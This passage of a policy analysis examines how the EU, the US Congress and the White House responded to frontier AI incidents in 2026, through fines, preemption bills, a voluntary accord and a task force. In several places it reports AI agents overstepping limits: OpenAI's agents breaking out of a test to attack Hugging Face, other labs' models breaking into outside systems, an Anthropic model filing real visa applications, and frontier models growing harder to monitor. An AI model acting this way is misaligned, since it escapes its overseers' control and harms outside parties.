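That year without fines was also a delay, which legislators wrote into the original Act. In 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised concerns about cyberattacks, the Commission could only ask for access to it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, but that Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same for Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

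The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, prepared for that date. On 20 July the Commission adopted detailed enforcement procedures, including rules on access to models for evaluation, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

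The powers began on 2 August. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Commission privately about their agents' attacks before announcing them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Some questions were about the security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

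It is unclear how much force these requests had. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, companies don't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, though they can be fined for a misleading answer. Requests about models are made under a different article of the Act, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as legally binding. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then conduct its own evaluation of a model.

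On 11 September the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A politician hoping to avoid attention would not normally advertise such a power, because if something goes wrong, people will ask why the Commission didn't use it.

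The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks themselves: how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

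Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

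One reason to move carefully is that the Act may not cover what happened. The agents attacked during tests, and the Act exempts some research and development done before a product reaches the market. Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption extends, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The case against the companies would be that providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development. If the Commission opened a case and lost on this point, every laboratory would learn that the Act did not cover its internal tests.

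Pressure from the US government gives the Commission another reason for caution. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Soares reports that researchers and campaigners, including the group SaferAI, had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI thought the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years.

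### Whether Europe is putting off a decision on frontier AI

The Omnibus is poor evidence that the EU is avoiding the question of catastrophic risk. The EU made the basic decision in 2024, when it put binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, and it kept to the dates for those duties despite requests from industry to move them. They include the duty to assess whether a frontier model could carry out a cyberattack. The rules postponed to December 2027 are a different part of the law, though they do matter for some severe harms because they cover AI in critical infrastructure.

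The Omnibus confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot shift the blame to 27 national authorities if it neglects this duty.

The argument that the EU has delayed would be stronger if it rested on enforcement. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had asked many questions but had not publicly opened a formal case. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarizes, complained that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power. The Omnibus says the AI Office should have adequate staff and money but does not specify how much, so it is hard to tell whether the Commission will be able to do this.

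Five months is not long for a first case under an untested law, and the Commission spent part of that time collecting evidence it would need. If by the end of January it has neither opened proceedings nor explained why the replies satisfied it, the suspicion that it is stalling will be much harder to dismiss.

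## The United States Congress and the proposed freeze on state AI laws

Unlike the European Union, the United States has no federal law on frontier AI, so most of the duties developers have there come from states such as California. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to freeze state AI laws for ten years. This would have been preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress often preempts state rules to replace them with federal ones, but the freeze would have put almost nothing in their place.

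### The ten-year freeze

Republicans added the freeze to a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The version that the House of Representatives passed would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decision systems, except general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Ted Cruz of Texas, who sponsored the freeze in the Senate, made it a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money.

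The main argument for preemption, then and since, is that a company selling the same software everywhere can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), points to laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing that a patchwork of state laws helps "deep-pocketed" companies most, because they can afford to comply (quoted in Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026).

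Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects if companies adopt AI faster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

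For frontier AI, the patchwork is much smaller than those numbers suggest. Only about one bill in nine became law, and the bills covered everything from deepfakes to workplace surveillance. By 2026 three states had frontier safety laws, which were fairly similar. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called this "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress does.

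On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced the vote. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

Cruz's vote looks like jumping on the bandwagon, but the freeze was certain to lose by then, so he would have gained nothing by voting for it. The lopsided result also protected other senators, because 52 of the 53 Republicans took the popular side and the vote doesn't show which of them had wanted the freeze a week earlier.

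The July vote was more a retreat from a losing position than a change of mind, at least for the Republicans who kept supporting preemption. That autumn, supporters tried to revive the freeze in the annual defence bill. A letter to congressional leaders from Rep. Matsui's office (2025) opposed the attempt, which also failed.

### An executive order and a four-page framework

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which moved against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

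The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to decide which state laws were onerous. According to the National Law Review, it also called for the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on AI and "truthful outputs", and for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January. By May, about two months after the deadline, the Commerce Department had not finished its evaluation, and the work of both regulators had also stalled. States continued to legislate. Connecticut's governor, for example, signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

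A president can sue states and withhold some money from them, but he can't repeal their laws. Even Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that the order "can't preempt state legislative action", a remark that House Science Committee Democrats quoted.

In a four-page framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework imposed no duties and overrode no state law. The White House recommended relying on existing agencies instead of creating an AI regulator, and it opposed state laws that regulate how companies develop models.

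Opposition to regulation on principle and pressure from the industry explain the order better than blame avoidance does. Trump had openly backed an unpopular position, which politicians trying to avoid blame don't usually do. The framework returned the question to Congress, but it would be unfair to call this buck-passing, because the White House never had the power to preempt state laws by itself.

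### Three years instead of ten

By April 2026, members of both parties were talking openly about severe risks. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable held soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place.

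On 4 June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, for three years no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of AI models (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). In return, large frontier developers would have federal duties for the first time.

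They would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check every six months whether they were following them. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the audit and transparency rules would expire after three years, along with the preemption, unless Congress renewed them.

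If Congress ignored the subject again, an expiry date would automatically give the states their powers back and end the companies' single standard, so the industry would have a strong reason to resume negotiations. But the federal duties would lapse on the same day. Three years, which the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" in December, is also a long time to stop states from responding to new dangers.

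The sponsors preferred to say that they were "federalizing" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, not preempting them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill makes no distinction between the two. The change of name is a mild case of redefining the issue, and it did not persuade opponents. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the plan a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum for state protection into a federal maximum.

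More than 200 state legislators, split almost equally between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The White House was wary of the draft because it distrusted any strict requirements on companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

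These objections make the bargain difficult. Safety groups want the duties but can't accept the preemption that companies want, though companies could accept some of the duties. Neither part would pass alone, and people on both sides object to the full package.

The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, $100 million a year. Its appropriation at the time was $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Congress sets that budget, so members who say they need to understand the technology before regulating it could already have voted to spend more on evidence.

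### Eleven bills and no vote

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as a single bill, because it covered subjects from school lessons to cybersecurity. The sponsors instead split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. In July, the House Science Committee approved the ones it had received. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

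There was a good practical reason for the split. Suppose that each of eight committees has an 80 per cent chance of approving its part of a bill before the session ends, and that they decide independently. The chance that all eight approve it is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. If the parts travel separately, each has an 80 per cent chance of getting through its own committee. (The numbers are invented.)

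The disadvantage of splitting the AI draft is that Congress can pass the easy parts without passing the hard one. The split separated research programmes and scholarships, which few members would oppose, from the rules on catastrophic risk, which went into their own bill. By contrast, the commissions that closed military bases worked because Congress had to accept or reject the whole list.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement from Trahan's office, one of the bill's Republican supporters, Erin Houchin of Indiana, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill has three levels of duties, and companies at the higher levels must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

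| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire an outside verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

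The computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. But the bill would give the US government a power well beyond the June draft's audits and fines. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, if a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one.

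That arrangement would make blame harder to avoid. A referral would give a dated warning to one named official with the power to act on it, and under the bill nobody else in the federal government could restrict a model on these grounds.

Trahan and Obernolte had also narrowed the preemption. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but states would keep their other powers over AI. The change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge. Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted the preemption removed and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (*ARI's FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

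The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November, after which the leaders could combine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said. Congress had not passed the act by the start of December.

Nobody has to oppose a bill to stop it at this stage. A committee's chair controls its agenda and usually decides which bills reach a vote, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains. If the committee approves a bill, the Speaker and other majority-party leaders decide whether the whole House votes on it. A chair who is busy with other matters hasn't rejected the bill, nor has a Speaker who leaves it off the calendar, and ordinary members can truthfully say they never had the chance to vote for it.

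Ordinary members have more power than that excuse implies. If 218 of them, a majority of the House, sign a discharge petition, they can bring a bill to the floor without its committee's approval. On 16 September, 107 Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Members risk nothing by signing a letter, and it makes the Speaker responsible for what happens next. But the letter may also have been the most that 107 members of a minority party could do.

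None of this shows that the Republican leaders were avoiding the issue out of fear. The FRONTIER Act was only eight weeks old in September, and the August recess took up much of that time. Congress also struggles to pass most bills.

Still, congressional leaders can put AI on the agenda when they want to. Congress passed a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In November 2026, after a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia, Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to China to the defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The law on intimate images had victims whom everyone could sympathize with and the export limits had a foreign rival, but a bill against catastrophic risk has neither until something goes wrong.

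Money is another possible explanation. Leading the Future, a political committee funded partly by OpenAI's president and other technology investors, had $100 million. It spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* describes this campaign and reports that members of the House Democrats' AI commission had received unusually large support from AI interests. Even legislators who take no money from such a committee may be influenced by seeing it spend against others.

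The Democrats also had reasons to wait. Jeffries had created the commission in December 2025 to study AI throughout 2026, an election year. In June the commission's co-chairs said the Obernolte-Trahan draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). They may have been right about the draft, but a party that expects to win the next election also has an incentive to wait, because it could get better terms and all the credit a few months later.

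### What voters were angry about

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given the party a mandate to deal with AI.

In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that about 76 per cent would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found much the same, although data centers were not the most important issue. Most Republicans also didn't want one nearby, but most of those who didn't still voted Republican.

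These polls are weak evidence of what people think about frontier AI. People who object to a data center may be worried about electricity prices, the environment or losing their jobs, and a law requiring safety audits would help with none of those. But CBS did find that people who expect AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centers. A survey earlier in the year asked about regulation directly, and 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little about AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans.

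Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, jumped on the bandwagon much more clearly than Cruz did with his vote. Abbott had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition to data centers grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for them. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who went on to defeat him, called it a pause "in name only".

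The switch didn't save Abbott's job. We can't tell from one election whether it caused his defeat, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the political committees supporting AI struggled to turn their spending into victories.

### The new majority's choices

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Federal officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and companies would have to meet disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's reporting that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

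Trahan went from defending a three-year preemption to nearly giving it up within six months. An advertising campaign in her own state had opposed it, so she may also have jumped on the bandwagon. Bargaining explains the change at least as well, because in June she needed Republican votes to pass anything in the House, and from January she won't.

She will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and the Democrats will be four short. If Trump vetoes a bill, the Democrats would need 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming everyone votes. The new version offers Republicans and the industry little in return for their support, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

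Democrats could therefore pass a strong bill in the House and see it fail. They could claim credit for it and blame the Senate or the president, but developers would not have to do anything differently. A weaker bill that both parties could accept would protect the public more, but some Democratic supporters would see it as a surrender.

In October Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, declined to rule out a select committee on AI. Semafor then reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea.

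These chairs were fighting to keep control of AI policy rather than passing the buck, which suggests that they expect AI to bring them more credit than trouble. They also have a reasonable objection to a select committee, which usually can't send bills to the floor. If it could only hold hearings, Congress would have one more place to refer the problem, without the power to advance legislation. But leaving AI to the existing committees means that eight of them could still each wait for the others to act.

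Many of the promises so far are to hold investigations, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects them. A hearing is quick to arrange and directs blame at companies or the administration without making any voter worse off. It can also turn up evidence that legislators need, particularly about incidents that AI companies haven't disclosed. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to investigate AI failures quickly.

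Whether inaction is now riskier than acting depends on the politician's position. In the invented calculation, acting brought 6 units of blame, and the danger had a 20 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100. On those figures, waiting is worse only for someone whose perceived responsibility is above 6 / (0.2 × 100), or 0.3. Few voters would put 30 per cent of the blame for a missing law on one of the 435 members of the House, but they might well put that much on a Speaker, or on a committee chair who had kept the bill from a vote.

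Until January, Republicans decide which bills get a hearing, and Democrats can say that they asked for a vote. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, every unpassed bill from the old one lapses, including all 11 from the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Their sponsors will have to introduce them again, and Democrats will decide which ones get a hearing.

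## The White House response to the AI incidents of 2026

While Congress left its AI bills in committee, the White House responded to each of the year's main warnings about frontier AI with a voluntary measure. President Trump could probably have gone further without Congress, because his predecessor had done so.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to test their most powerful models and report the results to the government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. Later that year the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute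 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In 2025 WIRED reported that the government's standards agency had never published its study of a red-teaming exercise, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The agency held the study back while Biden was still president, reportedly for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. This looks like agenda limitation by officials rather than the president, though the account comes from unnamed sources.

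| Signal in 2026 | What the White House did next |
|---|---|
| April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | June: order inviting developers to submit models for review |
| July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | August: private agreement with companies on how the reviews work |
| September: OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" | Trump rejects guardrails, then signs a voluntary accord |
| October: Anthropic discloses more unintended actions by its models | New task force tells companies to report incidents immediately |

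The sequence of events doesn't prove that each signal caused the response beside it. The August agreement, for example, was already due under the June order.

### From an "FDA for AI" to a 30-day review

Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on a scale that worried security officials, because an attacker with a similar model could do the same. The National Law Review reports that in early May the administration was considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, which decide whether a drug may go on sale.

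By late May the White House had a draft order and had invited AI executives to the signing. It cancelled the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" that could endanger America's lead over China.

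He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, with the government's review cut from 90 days to 30 after the three men's campaign. Lennett points out that the May draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing, so their campaign was not what killed the FDA idea.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, but the order does not require them to.

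The rest of the order dealt with the danger more directly. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen the government's own cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and distribute repairs. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer no matter whose model is used to attack it. The White House therefore did respond to Mythos, but it chose to protect the possible victims without requiring anything of the developers.

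At a White House meeting on 4 August, the leading companies agreed to a framework for the reviews, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from reports and an unnamed source. The framework apparently covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk", without clearly defining either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

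There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knows the test could train a model to do well on it, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help an attacker. Neither reason justifies hiding from the public what kinds of model the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer, who wants much less regulation than that group, also objected to the secrecy and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

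Secrecy also protects officials, because outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed the line. The failure to define risk thresholds after the Seoul summit had the same effect. Nolan reports that an assortment of officials will run the reviews instead of a single agency, so it would also be hard to know whom to hold responsible. The White House may have chosen this arrangement for reasons other than avoiding blame.

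### Trump rejects guardrails

Mythos had shown what a criminal might do with a powerful model, but in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. No federal official had clear power to stop the release on those grounds. Two days later OpenAI began giving the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its most powerful cyber abilities.

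Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. He worried that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet within six to 12 months. Trump replied on 14 September in a series of posts, described in Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

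He was milder when he spoke by phone to a technology conference that day. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes him as saying, "We have to be a little bit careful," but he added that this didn't mean stopping an industry.

Calling a danger a hoax disputes the harm, which is one of the two parts of blame. The other part is responsibility, but in his remark about a strong president, Trump claimed personal responsibility for keeping AI safe. If an AI system later causes a disaster, his opponents will quote that remark, so a politician who was mainly trying to avoid blame would not have made it. Trump may have been confident that nothing would go wrong, or he may have welcomed the outrage, as Flinders and Hinterleitner think some politicians do.

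### What the companies promised

Fifteen days later Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
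|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking | How good the controls must be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | How quickly |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent assessment of the controls | Who the auditor is and how it tests |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | What happens if they don't |

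Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. None of its four layers involves telling the government or the public what the auditor finds. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

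Biden also obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies, in July and September 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that models have since become much more powerful. In 2023 voluntary promises were a reasonable first step because nobody knew much about how such models would behave. By September 2026 several real attacks had occurred, and the FRONTIER Act already contained versions of similar safeguards that the government could enforce. The accord's signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn their steps into law as the technology evolves.

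The accord could still have some legal effect. The National Law Review points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already applies consumer protection law to companies' claims about the safety of their AI. If a company publicly promises an independent audit and never has one, the FTC might accuse it of misleading its customers. But the company could keep its promise by hiring an undemanding auditor.

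The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors who make agreements risk breaking antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law requiring every company to take the same precautions would mostly remove this problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its rivals.

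### Who answers if the accord fails

If a model passed its audit and then shut down the computers of a chain of hospitals, the developer would get most of the blame, because under the accord "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The developer could cite the audit, as a developer in California could. But the auditor, unlike California's verifiers, would have no official criteria to cite, because the accord sets none.

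American companies were already deciding for themselves whether their models were safe enough to release. Trump declined to take that decision from them and signed a page stating that it was theirs. In the calculation about whether to act or wait, this could lower his perceived responsibility much as delegation does. It is not quite buck-passing, though, because he gave up no power.

"Circling the wagons", or sharing an unpopular decision, fits better. The decision was to let the companies police themselves, when most Americans wanted the government to do more. The people who signed had been quarrelling in public two weeks earlier. Signing makes it harder for the companies to complain that the White House set no rules, and for the White House to call them reckless. Each party also has an interest in the others keeping their promises, because one bad failure would discredit them all.

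Weaver's account still fits awkwardly, since he was writing about politicians, and the companies had their own reasons to sign. Amodei had already been asking for outside evaluators. Signing also did not protect Trump very well from blame, because his signature will be on the accord if it fails.

The arrangement also depends on directors who can stand up to a chief executive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and one of the signatories, resigned in November during a scandal. The board said it did not intend to bring him back but reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, according to Lau and colleagues. Although the scandal had nothing to do with model safety, it is hard to expect a board committee to overrule a chief executive about a dangerous model if the president may take the chief executive's side.

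### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

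The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also consider how to improve the response to AI incidents under existing legal powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It therefore has no new powers over developers. Asking for a report postpones a decision until about February 2027, but four months is short compared with Britain's two years.

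Appointing Clayton gives the public an official to hold responsible and Trump someone to blame. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), has no background in the technology industry. He also has to run the intelligence agencies. If a serious AI incident happens during his tenure, critics will ask why Trump chose him, which would bring their attention back to the president.

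Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows the model from Wall Street, where a private body called FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. FINRA has that power because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join it, and it is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Without a similar law, an AI body could expel a company but couldn't stop it from operating.

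The force faced its first test within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

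The Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It then put Michael in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published recommended practices for handling incidents during training, which were also voluntary.

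The complaint about late disclosure was fair. Companies had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But a public warning without a law to enforce it could make the delays worse.

In an invented example, a company finds an incident nobody else knows about. If it stays silent, there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders will find out and it will receive 100 units of blame, so the expected blame is 30 units. Reporting the incident brings 20 units for certain, so the company reports it. If officials publicly scold every company that comes forward, reporting might bring 35 units, and the company does better to say nothing. A legal penalty for concealment, equivalent to 50 units of blame, would raise the expected total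 for silence to 0.3 × 150 = 45, and the company would again do better to report, even with the scolding.

Officials seem to understand this problem when it comes to victims. On 12 November the force discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December, so even this protection partly depended on Congress.

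On 3 December the force met the companies again and set the accord's first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

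These dates are the biggest improvement to the accord since the signing, because journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. They can't tell from the answer whether the auditor is any good. The minimum standards are also internal to each company, so six companies could meet the same deadline with very different controls.

### Accountability or scapegoating

Officials and legislators also investigated the companies themselves. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, a day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

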